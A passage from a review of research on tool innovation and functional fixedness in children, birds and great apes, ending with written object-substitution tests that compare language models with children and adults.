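| Pencil and straw: right object first | Shown | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| | Not shown | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Invented sticks: right object first | Shown | 75% | 35% | 40% |
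| | Not shown | 75% | 95% | 80% |

The pencil and straw results only moderately support the idea that five-year-olds are immune. Their correct first choices also fell, from 80 to 60 per cent, and with 20 children in a group, that drop could be chance or a real effect. The results with the invented sticks are stronger evidence. The demonstration had no effect on the five-year-olds' first choices, and after seeing it they were significantly more likely than either older group to pick the right stick first.

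No child had seen the invented sticks before the experiment, and children in the function-shown condition saw each one used only once. The older children therefore can't have been more fixed because of years of practice with the sticks. The younger children had understood the demonstration too, since all the children who watched it could say what each stick was for before they started on the problem.

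### Why older children get stuck

Defeyter and German attribute this to a change, at about age six, in children's idea of what an object is for. For a five-year-old, any goal that someone pursues with an object counts as its function. An older child, like an adult, gives special status to the purpose its maker intended, a way of thinking called the design stance. When the experimenter lights the lamp with the stick, the older child takes lighting the lamp to be the stick's defining function, which then blocks ideas for other uses. Defeyter and German suspect that younger children can't easily think this way because it requires keeping track of both the maker's and the user's intentions.

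A simpler account is that recent use primes one function. People who have just seen a stick make light keep thinking of it as a light-maker, whatever its designer intended. Priming must play some part, because seven-year-olds know what pencils and straws are for without a demonstration, yet 95 per cent of those who saw no demonstration chose the right object first. Knowing an object's function therefore isn't enough to cause fixedness in this task, and something has to bring the function to mind. But priming alone doesn't explain why the same demonstration affected seven-year-olds and not five-year-olds.

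The older children are more susceptible to fixedness, but it is less clear that a grasp of design is the reason. The experimenter told the children that a character called Zig "uses" the sticks for making light and music, and said nothing about who had made them or why. Defeyter and German acknowledge that another psychologist, Deborah Kelemen, found no relation between children's understanding of design and how fixed they were. They reply that the early understanding she measured may be too fragile to cause fixedness. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) describe a wider debate over whether young children who link an object's structure to its function are thinking about its designer.

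A different kind of task provides some evidence for the design account. When Defeyter and German asked children to list uses for a brick or a blanket, seven-year-olds tended to give variations on the standard use, such as building a wall, a school or a castle. Five-year-olds came up with more uses that were truly different, such as stopping a door from blowing shut. The older children's search evidently stayed closer to the usual function even though nobody had just demonstrated it. But listing uses for these same two objects did not predict which children made a hook, so it may be a poor guide to what children do with an object in hand.

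Cutting, Apperly and colleagues (2019), in *Is tool modification more difficult than innovation?*, came closer to directly testing whether the maker's purpose affects how children use a tool. They gave the hook task to 104 children aged five to eight, with one straight pipe cleaner and one already bent into a hook too large to work. The experimenter told some children that someone had made the hook for a similar task, others that someone had made it for a different task, and the rest that it had bent by accident in a bag. These stories had no detectable effect on which pipe cleaner children tried first or on how many succeeded (22 overall).

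This counts against a strong influence of the maker's purpose, though not decisively. Only about 17 children in each age group received each story, too few to reveal a small effect. Cutting and colleagues point out that children know pipe cleaners as craft materials that anyone may bend, so one person's plans for a pipe cleaner may have little influence on them.

### Toddlers, infants and the Shuar

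Other experiments suggest that children form firm ideas about what a tool is for well before age six. Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, showed two-, three- and four-year-olds two differently shaped tools that could each switch on a light, but demonstrated only one. They then asked the children which tool they needed for the light and which for crushing a cracker, which both tools could do. Across two sessions a few days apart, the two-year-olds chose the demonstrated tool 77 per cent of the time for the light and 31 per cent of the time for the cracker. The four-year-olds chose it 86 per cent of the time for the light and 23 per cent for the cracker.

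Convenience alone doesn't explain this preference. In a separate experiment with a toy launcher, four- and five-year-olds usually chose the tool they had seen used, even when it was out of easy reach or inside a tightly closed container and the other tool was easy to get.

Differences between the tasks may explain why two-year-olds reserved a tool for one job while five-year-olds were immune to fixedness. The two-year-olds crushing a cracker had another tool that worked just as well, so they lost nothing by setting the demonstrated one aside. In the tube task, only one object could free the toy. A child may believe that a stick is for making light and still push with it when nothing else will reach. If so, Casler and Kelemen measured which tool children prefer, while Defeyter and German measured whether knowing a tool's function stops children from solving a problem.

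Infants can also show functional fixedness. In 2007, Barrett, Davis and Needham gave children aged 12 to 18 months a box that lit up when they used the handle end of a spoon on it. Rawlings reports that the infants found this difficult but were more flexible with an unfamiliar tool of a similar shape. Their habit of holding spoons by the handle is a more likely explanation than reasoning about what spoons were designed for. This suggests that long experience can produce fixedness, although the invented sticks show that such experience isn't necessary. The five-year-olds' immunity may therefore be limited to functions they have just seen, and might not extend to a grip they have practised for years.

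Researchers have also asked whether fixedness comes from growing up among specialised objects such as staplers and corkscrews. People who own few manufactured things and use each for many jobs might be freer to improvise. In *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, German and Barrett (2005) tested 29 Shuar people aged 12 to 25 in Ecuadorian Amazonia, where families live by hunting and gardening. They had to build a tower using a cardboard box and then bridge a toy river with a spoon. In the function-shown condition, the building materials were inside the box and the spoon stood in a cup of rice.

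People in that condition were slower to pick up the spoon and to finish the bridge. They were also slower to pick up the box, but that difference was only marginally significant, even on a test that assumed the direction of the effect. They took no longer to finish the tower. So the Shuar participants seem to show fixedness, at least with the spoon. But German and Barrett had no comparison group from an industrial society, so the study could not show whether they were less fixed than other people.

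### Two opposite age trends

Children get better at making hooks as they grow up, but they seem to get worse at repurposing a box or a stick. In the larger box experiment, older children did better than younger ones unless they saw the box being used as a container. When the objects lay beside the box, success rose from 65 per cent at age five to 89 per cent at age seven. When the objects were inside it, success fell from 64 to 18 per cent.

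In the hook task, nobody shows children a usual use for the pipe cleaner. It starts out straight on the table, and it hardly has a usual use, since children twist pipe cleaners into whatever shapes they like. Rawlings suggests that functional fixedness may help explain why children struggle to imagine a pipe cleaner as a hook. If fixedness were the main reason and followed the pattern found with boxes and sticks, the youngest children should do best, but they do worst. Fixedness could still hold back some older children.

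The tasks also differ in whether a suitable tool is already there. A box can support a tower as it is, but the child has to think of a new shape for a pipe cleaner before it can lift a bucket. The tube task can be compared with the unbending task because in both the child has to push something out of the middle of a tube. When nobody demonstrated the objects, 75 to 80 per cent of Defeyter and German's five-year-olds reached first for the one that was long enough. Fewer than half of the four- to five-year-olds in the unbending task straightened the pipe cleaner. The comparison is rough, because the second group was a little younger and had to succeed at the task rather than just choose the right object. But it fits the idea that younger children have more trouble imagining a changed object than finding a new use for an unchanged one.

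A ready-made tool doesn't always help, however. In a second experiment, Cutting and colleagues gave each of 163 children a straight pipe cleaner along with an oversized hook, a pipe cleaner with a twist in the middle, or a second straight one. Among the seven- to eight-year-olds, 16 of the 26 with two straight pipe cleaners made a hook of the right size, compared with 7 of 28 in each of the other groups. These figures include children who needed help manoeuvring their hook in an unusually narrow tube. The differences were not significant when only those who got the bucket out unaided were counted. Very few of the five- to six-year-olds succeeded in any group.

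Most of the older children tried the oversized hook first, so they apparently recognised the right kind of tool, but they rarely bent it to fit. Fixedness may explain some of this, but the twisted pipe cleaner hindered children just as much, even though it has no obvious function to fixate on and they were no more likely to try it first than the straight one. Cutting and colleagues suggest that the children saw two different-looking tools and assumed that one of them must be the answer, especially as an adult had supplied them. Using a hook of the right size had helped children in earlier research, so the effect of a ready-made tool depends partly on whether it works.

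### Changing the display and keeping the problem

To find out whether fixedness makes a problem hard, an experimenter should give two groups the same objects, goal and instructions, but show the object's usual function to only one group. If both groups fail, the problem is probably too hard for some other reason. If only the group that saw the usual function fails, the subjects can solve the problem, but seeing that function prevented them from doing so. An experimenter who always shows the function, or never does, can't distinguish these cases.

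Defeyter and German's tube task has several features worth copying. They demonstrated two objects, only one of which could solve the problem, so a child who favoured or avoided objects the experimenter had touched would not automatically pick the right one. Before and after the problem, they asked the children what the objects were for, to check that the demonstration had registered. They scored the first object chosen instead of relying on the total time, which depends partly on how well a child handles a stick. Invented objects let them control how much each child knew about the usual function, which is impossible with familiar objects such as pencils.

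Choosing how to show an object's usual function is harder. If the experimenter demonstrates the function explicitly, subjects may take this as a hint about how they are supposed to use the object. Leaving the object in its usual place, as Duncker did with the tacks, avoids this but makes the object harder to get at. German and Barrett preferred the second method for the Shuar to avoid such hints. An experimenter could run both versions, and should in any case tell subjects that they may use every object. The size of the fixedness effect is the difference in success rate between subjects who were shown the function and those who were not. In the larger box experiment, this difference was 71 percentage points for seven-year-olds and one point for five-year-olds.

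## Birds and apes: bent hooks and floating peanuts

Prior exposure is harder to control in birds and apes than in children. Researchers can show a child a newly invented stick and ask what it is for. They can't question an animal, and an adult animal brings to a test whatever it inherited and whatever it learned before anyone was watching. The clearest example is Betty, the crow whose wire hook inspired the children's hook task. Biologists found out what wild members of her species do with sticks only after she became famous.

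### Betty and the wire

Betty, a New Caledonian crow, made her first hook during an experiment on tool choice. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) reports that she and a male called Abel could choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of an upright tube. On the fifth trial, Abel removed the hooked wire. According to the University of Oxford's *Tool Manufacture*, Betty tried the straight wire without success, then wedged one end under some sticky tape and pulled the other end with her beak until it bent. She then lifted out the bucket.

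The researchers then left a single straight piece of garden wire, 9 centimetres long, on top of the tube. Seven trials didn't count because a bird dropped the wire where neither could get it back. In the other ten, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and Abel got it once with the wire still straight. Betty usually probed with the straight wire for about 15 seconds before she began to bend it. She sometimes used the tape to hold one end, and sometimes held the wire in her feet, three metres from the tube.

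Weir and colleagues reported that Betty had used ready-made wire hooks in the same apparatus but had never seen anyone bend one. Her only known experience of pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. As far as the researchers knew, she had nobody to copy and no chance to learn hook making through accidental reward. They also thought her technique would probably not work on natural materials. But Betty had hatched in the wild and was a juvenile when she was caught in March 2000, so nobody knew what she had done before then.

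Even on this account, Betty had an advantage over most children who take the hook task, because she already knew that a hook would lift the bucket. She still had to work out for herself how to make one from a straight wire.

Weir and Kacelnik (2006), in *A New Caledonian crow creatively re-designs tools*, tested whether the crow had merely hit on a movement that suited wire. They gave her aluminium strips, which called for different movements, and she had to bend the strip in some trials and unbend it in others. She soon developed new ways to bend the strips, and altered them appropriately in four of the five unbending trials.

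Her behaviour was less tidy than you would expect from these scores. With her first strip, she spent a long time trying to get the bucket before twisting the metal into a distorted shape that happened to work. When she first unbent a strip, she had already probed with it four times, and she then probed four more times, twice with each end. Weir and Kacelnik thought she might partly understand the problem but declined to conclude that she had planned her actions.

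### What wild crows do with sticks

In the wild, New Caledonian crows make hooked tools by snapping off a side branch and carving a hook from the joint where it met the stem. Biologists knew this in 2002, but not that the birds also bend their tools. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016), 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked sticks in field aviaries, and ten of the crows deliberately bent the shafts of some or all of their tools. They usually trapped the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill. One bird also pressed its sticks against hard surfaces, and another wedged them upright in holes and pulled them sideways, much as Betty had done with the wire.

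This evidence removes one of the main reasons for calling Betty's technique an invention. The technique works on natural materials, because the stems these crows prefer will hold a bend if the bird flexes them well past the shape it wants. The same forceful pull bends soft wire sharply. Betty may therefore have been using a routine typical of her species, whether she inherited it, had practised it before her capture, or both. Rutz and colleagues point out that eight other captive crows, described in an unpublished thesis, used all three of the wild birds' techniques on flexible metal.

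The material and the result were still new in Betty's case. Wild crows bend the shaft of a tool that already has a carved hook, which only adds some curve, whereas Betty made the hook itself by bending. In *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans*, Laumer and colleagues argue that she still qualifies as an innovator because she applied a known way of altering objects to a new material and a new problem. The aluminium strips are also evidence against the idea that she bent whatever she was given, since bending an already folded strip further would not have helped her. But wild crows often adjust their tools' shafts while foraging, so reshaping a tool that isn't working may also be routine for them.

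Rutz and colleagues say that adding a task Betty could solve without bending the wire would have been a simple way to make the experiment more informative. Such a task is a necessity control, a condition in which the subject doesn't need the tool, or here the alteration, to check that it acts only when acting helps. If Betty had bent the wire anyway, habit would be the better explanation. She tended to try the straight wire first, which suggests that she might have left a working one alone, but nobody tested this. She had used sticks and bamboo skewers in other tests with no reported bending, but those materials hardly bend. Rutz told Milius, in *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick* (2016), that the field evidence offers another explanation without disproving the original one.

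### Hook makers with other histories

One way to avoid the problem is to test a species that doesn't make hooks. In 2009, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave the task to four hand-raised rooks, and all four bent wire into hooks. Rutz and colleagues consider this the most convincing case of spontaneous hook bending in a bird, because people have long watched rooks closely and have not seen them use tools to forage. They add that someone still needs to check whether rooks bend twigs when building nests. The rooks had also used ready-made hooks in the same apparatus, so, like Betty, they already knew what shape they needed.

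Laumer and another team removed that help in a 2017 study of Goffin's cockatoos. Two birds made hooks, including one that had never used a hook. The same researchers' 2018 design for orangutans goes furthest in separating what an animal works out from what it has been given. Each orangutan started with the hardest version, a straight wire and a piece of string beside an upright tube. If an animal with no experience of hooks failed, the experimenters gave it a ready-made hook. If it still couldn't get the basket, they placed the hook under the handle in advance. After succeeding with help, the animal went back to the straight wire. The experimenters could therefore see how much help each animal needed, and help given to one could not inflate another's results.

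| Animals | Hooks used before | Natural behaviour that might help | Animals that bent a working hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Caledonian crows (2 tested) | Wire hooks in the same tube | Carving hooked sticks and bending their shafts | 1, Betty |
| Rooks (4 tested) | Hooks in the same tube | Possibly nest building | 4, three of them on the first trial |
| Goffin's cockatoos | None for one successful bird | Tool making by some wild individuals | 2, on their ninth and tenth trials |
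| Orangutans (5 adults tested) | A rigid hook in another task, for two of them | Building sleeping nests | 2 on the first trial, and 1 occasionally after help |

Pini took 1 minute 44 seconds to lift the basket for the first time, and Padana took 5 minutes 15 seconds. Pini had once used a rigid metal hook to pull in a bottle of juice, but Padana had not. Dokana had the same experience with a hook as Pini but soon lost interest. Her six-year-old daughter, Tanah, then took over and succeeded in 6 of 20 trials. Earlier experience with a hook was therefore not required for success and did not guarantee it.

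Laumer and colleagues also tested whether the two reliable hook makers would change their design. They fixed the basket to the bottom of the tube with Velcro, so a shallow hook would slip off the handle. Both animals made sharper bends. Pini's average angle fell from 137 to 69 degrees, mostly after her first seven trials, which suggests she learned from the shallow hooks that slipped.

The orangutans did better when they had to straighten a bent wire to push food out of a horizontal tube. Four of the five adults succeeded on the first trial, three of them in under a minute. The fifth succeeded after using a wire that was already straight. Children also find unbending easier. Chimpanzees did worse in a different task, in which Daniel Povinelli's team gave seven young chimpanzees a bent wire to straighten and push into a hole. Only one managed it, after demonstrations and separate training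 in unbending, so its tool use was learned.

The orangutans had some hints. Before the test, they watched an experimenter wind the wire round a pen nine times and had half an hour to handle it themselves. This was meant to match the practice some children had received, but it also showed the orangutans that wire bends. Pini and Padana were also the only adults who took the bending task first. The other three had already done the unbending task, and none of them made a hook without help. Task order made no difference to children, but five orangutans are too few to tell whether it affected them.

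### Water as a tool

All the animals in the hook task received an object that looks something like a tool, whereas in the floating peanut task the tool is water. A peanut lies out of reach in a fixed, upright, transparent tube, 26 centimetres deep and 5 wide, and the subject has to add enough water to float it to the top. There is no stick in the room. An ape has to carry the water in its mouth from a drinking dispenser and spit it into the tube.

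Natacha Mendes and two colleagues devised the task in 2007. Their five orangutans at Leipzig Zoo began with a peanut floating in a quarter-full tube, and all five got it out on the first trial. Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Performances of Apes and Human Children in the Floating Peanut Task*, gave the task to 19 chimpanzees and 5 gorillas at the same zoo. Over eight trials of up to 20 minutes, none of them put any water in the tube. They pulled, banged and bit the tube instead. Some chimpanzees collected water and spat it at the experimenter, so they could evidently carry and aim it.

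The researchers next tested 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda and ten orangutans at a sanctuary in Indonesia. They gave about half of the apes a floating peanut and the rest a peanut at the bottom of a dry tube. The dry version is the stricter test of innovation, because a floating peanut already shows the ape that water is relevant. Five chimpanzees solved the task. None of the orangutans did, although two spat some water into the tube.

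Hanus and colleagues also tested 72 children in Leipzig, replacing the dispenser with a transparent jug of water. Each child first watered some plants with the jug, so they would know the water was available, and then had eight minutes to get the peanut.

| Group | Peanut floating: solved | Peanut in a dry tube: solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ngamba chimpanzees | 3 of 12 | 2 of 13 |
| Sanctuary orangutans | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
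| Children aged 4 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Children aged 6 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Children aged 8 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Seeing the peanut floating helped the children. It made no clear difference to the chimpanzees, but so few of them solved the task that only a very large benefit would have shown up. Two of the chimpanzees that began with a dry tube solved the task, so an ape doesn't need to see water in the tube to think of adding some.

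The children's results also bear on why young children fail the hook task, because their difficulty seems to extend beyond imagining an object, such as a wire, in another shape. The peanut task required them to imagine the effect of water on the peanut, without reshaping anything. The four-year-olds had just poured water from the jug, but they mostly kept reaching for the peanut with their fingers. This fits the suggestion by Colbourne and colleagues that children struggle to picture a relation between objects that does not exist yet.

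The success rates don't show whether apes are better or worse at this than children. Every child who poured water got the peanut, but an ape needed between 2 and 12 mouthfuls, and four of the Ngamba chimpanzees added water but gave up too soon. If adding any water counts as having the right idea, 9 of the 25 Ngamba chimpanzees had it. Some of the four may have stopped because adding water didn't seem to be working, and others because they preferred to swallow it.

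### Checking that the ape spits for a reason

An ape that spits into a tube may be frustrated, or playing, or in the habit of spitting at things near food. Hanus and colleagues therefore gave ten successful Ngamba chimpanzees three kinds of trial in mixed order, four of each. In the necessity control, the peanut was stuck to the top of an empty tube, where the chimpanzee could take it without water. In another condition, the peanut lay on a platform beyond the tube, where the chimpanzee couldn't reach it and water couldn't help. The third was the ordinary problem with a dry tube. The chimpanzees spat about seven times as often when water could bring them the peanut as in either of the other conditions.

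The two control conditions rule out different explanations. If the sight of the tube were enough to trigger spitting, the chimpanzees should have spat when the peanut was at the top. If frustration were enough, they should have spat when it was on the platform. They rarely spat in either condition, so they were spitting to raise the peanut.

But six of the ten chimpanzees had originally failed the task and solved it only after watching a demonstration. The result therefore shows that the group used water selectively, though most of them had not thought of using it by themselves. A necessity control can show that a subject uses a tool for a purpose, but not that it invented that use. Trained animals can be just as selective, as the carrion crows were when they put their sticks back after the feeder had failed to deliver. All ten chimpanzees had also solved the task before the controls began,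 so they might have learned from reward when spitting works.

### A water dispenser the apes knew too well

Hanus and colleagues wondered why chimpanzees in Uganda solved the task and those in Leipzig did not. The Leipzig chimpanzees had always drunk from the dispenser in the test room, while the Ugandan sanctuary had installed one only a few days before testing. Perhaps the Leipzig chimpanzees saw their dispenser only as a place to drink, which would be a case of functional fixedness.

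The idea came from the behaviour of Frodo, a Leipzig chimpanzee whom another team was training to demonstrate the solution. Frodo would not use the old dispenser for the task, whatever the trainers did to draw his attention to it, although he took water from a bottle, a hose, a bowl, a new dispenser, and even a jet from the wall a few centimetres from the old dispenser.

To test the idea, the researchers put a new dispenser of a different colour in the room and left the old one working. They tested 16 of the chimpanzees that had failed and 3 that had never tried. Five spat water into the tube, always using water from the new dispenser, and two of them got the peanut.

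That choice is the best evidence for fixedness, but the new dispenser's novelty could also explain it. A new fitting on the wall attracts attention, and an ape that plays with it will end up with a mouthful of water near the tube. For seven of the animals, the new dispenser was also about 60 centimetres closer. The study had no group retested with only the old dispenser, which would have shown how many chimpanzees find the solution when given more time. Hanus and colleagues thought this omission unlikely to matter, because apes that solve the task nearly always do so on the first or second trial.

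The original difference between the two groups is also less certain than it looks. Five of the 25 Ngamba chimpanzees solved the task and none of the 19 others did, a gap that would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. The difference in how many added any water, 9 against none, is much firmer, because it would arise by chance only about 6 times in 1,000. So something did make the Ngamba chimpanzees readier to use water, but the two groups also differed in upbringing, housing and experience of experiments.

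Other apes have not behaved as the fixedness account predicts. The five Leipzig orangutans solved the task at once with a dispenser they had always known, and the Indonesian orangutans failed with a new one. Ebel, Schmelz and colleagues (2019) report in *Innovative problem solving in great apes* that, years later, an experimenter tested Frodo with the familiar dispenser by mistake, and Frodo used it to add five mouthfuls of water to the tube. He had plenty of practice at the task by then, so this doesn't show that he was never fixated, but whatever had held him back did not last. Fixedness in apes remains a reasonable suggestion, but nobody has tested it with a comparison like Defeyter and German's, in which the groups differ only in whether they are shown the object's usual function.

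### Hiding the peanut

When an ape spits into a transparent tube, it sees the peanut rise. It may have spat without a plan, noticed that the peanut came closer and carried on. It would then be learning from feedback within a single trial, which would look the same as planning to an observer. Mendes and colleagues suggested using an opaque tube with one hole near the top, so that the ape could not see the peanut until it was almost out.

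Ebel and colleagues gave this version to 24 chimpanzees who had never seen the task, at a sanctuary in Kenya. In two ten-minute sessions, none added any water. In the next two sessions, each chimpanzee first found the tube full, with the peanut floating at the top, and then faced a dry one. One chimpanzee, Jane, then solved the task by spitting in mouthfuls of water without pausing. Two others added some water but stopped. In the last two sessions, chimpanzees watched a person fill the tube from a bottle, but no more of them solved the task.

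Jane had seen the result she needed but had never seen anyone produce it, much like a child who has seen a finished hook and has to work out how to bend one. She could not see the peanut move, so watching it get closer can't have kept her going. Ebel and colleagues acknowledge that she might have been more willing to persist because she had just been rewarded at that tube.

Apes that already knew the solution did much better with the opaque tube. Ebel and colleagues retested 13 chimpanzees and orangutans, nearly all of which had solved the transparent version before. Ten solved it again, and seven of those ten then solved the opaque version. Apes that have learned what to do apparently don't need to see the peanut rise. The researchers then made holes in the opaque tube so that it could never fill. The five chimpanzees spat a median of 24 times into a tube that leaked visibly at the front,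 and 10 times into one that leaked out of sight at the back. An ape that understood the problem might be expected to give up sooner when it could see the leak, but the numbers varied so much between individuals that this is weak evidence either way.

An orangutan was the first ape to solve the opaque version without help. *Raising the level* (Sebastián-Enesco, Amezcua-Valmala and colleagues, 2021) tested two orangutans at Madrid Zoo that had never taken part in an experiment, after a third showed no interest. The opaque tube came first, then the dry transparent one, and the floating peanut last, so that the animals could not carry a solution from an easier version over to a harder one. Dahi got the peanut out of the opaque tube on his first trial. Ron failed with both dry tubes but succeeded as soon as he saw a peanut floating, and after that he could solve the dry version too.

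Dahi's success is hard to explain by visual feedback, because the first three of his four mouthfuls of water changed nothing that he could see. Nearly 16 minutes passed between his first mouthful and the moment he got the peanut, compared with less than 2 minutes on average in later trials. An ape that knew from the start that it had to fill the tube could have done so much faster. Dahi may have had a vague idea that water might help, or he may have spat now and then for some other reason until the peanut appeared. In the control trials at the end, he spat into the tube seven times when it was dry, twice when the peanut was within reach at the top, and never when the peanut was on a table outside.

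Dahi's result also makes the chimpanzees' failure harder to interpret. He first spat after about eight and a half minutes and got the peanut after 24 minutes. His trials lasted up to 25 minutes, while the Kenyan chimpanzees had ten minutes at a time. With a ten-minute limit, he would have failed his first session. One Ngamba chimpanzee that solved the dry transparent tube also needed more than 13 minutes. Ebel and colleagues inferred from the 24 failures that apes need visual feedback to find the solution unaided, but the failures don't establish that, because the sessions were so short and so few apes solved even the transparent version.

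### Insight or trial and error

Researchers have argued since the early twentieth century about what happens in an animal's mind when it solves such a problem. Edward Thorndike held that animals solve problems only by trial and error, gradually learning to repeat whatever brings a reward. Wolfgang Köhler, who worked with chimpanzees on Tenerife, saw some of them fail with familiar methods, give up, and later return with a different method that worked immediately. He called this insight. *Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines* (Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg, 2021) adopts a definition of insight as a sudden understanding or solution that comes from reorganising how one represents the problem.

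In the floating peanut task, the Ngamba chimpanzees that succeeded made a median of about 25 useless attempts on the tube with their hands and feet before their first success, and about one per trial afterwards. Hanus and colleagues regard this sudden switch as insightful, but say they can't tell whether the apes foresaw what the water would do before they first spat.

In *Tool-related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows* (2007), Bluff, Weir and colleagues warn that no single experiment can distinguish an animal that understands how its tools work from one that relies on reward. They reason that the first should solve most new problems within a few trials, while the second should usually fail at first. Success on the first trial seems decisive because the animal has had no earlier trials to learn from. But they point out that a task is never completely new to an animal that is willing to attempt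 it, that it stops being new after one trial, and that an adult can always generalise to some extent from earlier experience.

A single trial can also be long enough for an animal to learn a good deal. In their first trials, Padana altered her wire three times and Pini five times, trying to hook the basket in between. The Ngamba chimpanzees took about 8 to 14 minutes to get their first peanut. First-trial success therefore rules out only the possibility that the animal needed a reward from this apparatus before it could produce the whole solution. The animal may still have succeeded by accident, by using feedback from partial progress, or by repeating a routine it already knew. To narrow down these explanations, a researcher has to record what the subject did during the trial and, where possible, hide the signs of progress.

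An early success does not always last. One Ngamba chimpanzee, Katie, solved the task on her first trial, spat on her second without getting the peanut, and then stopped spitting. A young male also succeeded on his first try with a dry tube but could not do it again until the experimenters half filled the tube for him, apparently because he had trouble getting water into the opening. Both met the definition of innovation, which requires only one success, but neither immediately gained a reliable method.

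Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg think insight versus learning is partly a false choice. Research on people suggests that insight can draw on things learned long before, including weak associations that were never rewarded. In their view, animal researchers have tended to define insight as excluding learning, and have sometimes inferred insight only because they saw no gradual improvement. They also point out that a person can solve any "insight problem" by ordinary analysis, so solving one doesn't show which process the person used. They don't think scores on such tasks can settle the debate, and they recommend borrowing methods from human neuroscience.

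Bluff and colleagues also criticise sceptics who explain an animal's success by a lucky combination of things it had learned before. Such explanations are usually guesses, because nobody has a full record of an adult animal's life, and they become less plausible as the combination becomes more far-fetched. Bluff and colleagues therefore put more weight on a series of altered problems, such as those using Betty's aluminium strips and the orangutans' Velcro, than on one striking success. An orangutan that stumbles on the use of water is as much an innovator as one that foresees it, but the second would probably do better on the next unfamiliar problem.

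### What a few animals can show

One animal's success can show that a behavior is possible. Padana's first hook shows that an orangutan can make a hook without having used one before, even if every other orangutan fails. This claim depends on an accurate record of Padana's history, so a researcher with one successful subject should worry less about statistics than about what the subject had seen before the test.

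Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. When none of 24 chimpanzees solves a task, the true success rate among similar chimpanzees could still be as high as about 14 per cent. A chimpanzee that fails may also succeed later. Sandra, a Leipzig chimpanzee, failed all 12 trials with Hanus and colleagues, then solved the dry transparent tube without help when Ebel and colleagues tested her with an open container of water.

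A large enough difference can show up even in small groups. All five orangutans in Leipzig solved the peanut task and none of the ten in Indonesia did, a split that would arise by chance about once in 3,000 times. The cause is unclear. Ebel and colleagues note that the Leipzig orangutans were Sumatran and the Indonesian ones Bornean, a separate species. The Indonesian animals were also young, had grown up in a sanctuary and lost interest quickly. Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues found that one of their two orangutans needed to see the peanut floating and the other did not, so individuals differ a good deal even within one zoo.

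The same few animals also appear in many of the studies. Padana, Dokana and Raja, three of the five adults in the hook experiment, were among the experienced apes that Ebel and colleagues retested with the peanut. They have spent years solving puzzles for researchers in Leipzig. Their successes on the two tasks are good evidence of what these three orangutans can do, but they don't count as two independent samples of orangutans in general.

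## Written tests of object substitution in language models

Language models are programs trained to predict text, so researchers can't hand them a wire and watch whether they make a hook. Researchers therefore began testing them for tool innovation with written problems. Each problem described a job, ruled out the usual tool and listed a few other objects to choose from.

Choosing a tool from a list is easier than thinking of one, just as the four-year-olds found it easier to pick out a hook than to make one, which they rarely did. A high score on a substitution test shows that a model can recognise a workable tool when it is listed, but may overstate how often the model would think of that tool unprompted.

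### Drawing a circle without a compass

Most later work responds to *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). The paper describes language models as a cultural technology, like print or libraries, that gives people access to what others have already written. If that is right, a model should do well at identifying which objects people usually mention together, but poorly at finding an unusual substitute for one of them.

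In one problem used by Yiu and colleagues, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with compasses but doesn't help. The teapot has nothing to do with geometry, but its round bottom can be traced. The stove is irrelevant. They also asked which of the three would "go best" with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

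Forty-two children aged three to seven watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults also took part. (A conference abstract of the same study, *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, reports 40 adults.) Five language models received the questions as text. Their answers sometimes changed with the order of the options, so the researchers asked each model every question six times, once in each possible order, and averaged the results. Random choice would score 33 per cent.

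| Who answered | Chose the associated object when asked what "goes best" | Chose the workable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The "goes best" question is a useful control because a model that always named the most closely associated object would get every one of those questions right and every substitution problem wrong. Based on its scores, GPT-4 must have switched from the associated object to the useful one on at least 59 per cent of the problems when the question changed. The older text-davinci-003 scored far below chance on substitution, which suggests that it strongly favoured the associated object. But any reply other than the right object scored zero, so unclear replies may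 also have lowered its score.

The scores show only that these five models did worse than people. Yiu and colleagues went further and concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation. But the models all learned mainly from text and scored between 9 and 76 per cent, so text can evidently teach much of this skill. GPT-4 also scored 9.3 points below the children, a smaller gap than the 10.5 points between the children and the adults, which nobody took as evidence that children can't innovate.

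The researchers had already softened their conclusion once, after adding GPT-4 to their tests. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), a first draft of the article, called the models "much less capable" than children and adults, while the published version says "less capable".

### Twenty new problems

The comparison between GPT-4 and the children comes from *Reasoning about Affordances*. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems with the same design and added a second lure to each. In one problem, the task is to carry water without a glass, and the options are a plate, a fork, a swimming cap and some rubber bands. The plate and fork are the lures because they go with glasses, but the swimming cap is the one that holds water. Choosing at random would score 25 per cent.

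In the first experiment, 100 people in the United Kingdom averaged about 86 per cent. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower when told to name an object and write nothing else. When told to evaluate each object before choosing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, it scored 85 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored far lower with either prompt.

Much of this gain seems to have come from letting the model write more than a name. In a second experiment, the ordinary prompt was changed to allow explanation, and GPT-4o scored 81 per cent without the step-by-step instruction. Adding the instruction raised its score by only 5 points. Evaluators who require one-word answers can therefore considerably underestimate a model.

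The second experiment had 296 human participants and two new conditions. One group chose from nine objects, of which four were associated with the missing tool, four were irrelevant and one would work. Another group saw the original four options as pictures.

| Who answered | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
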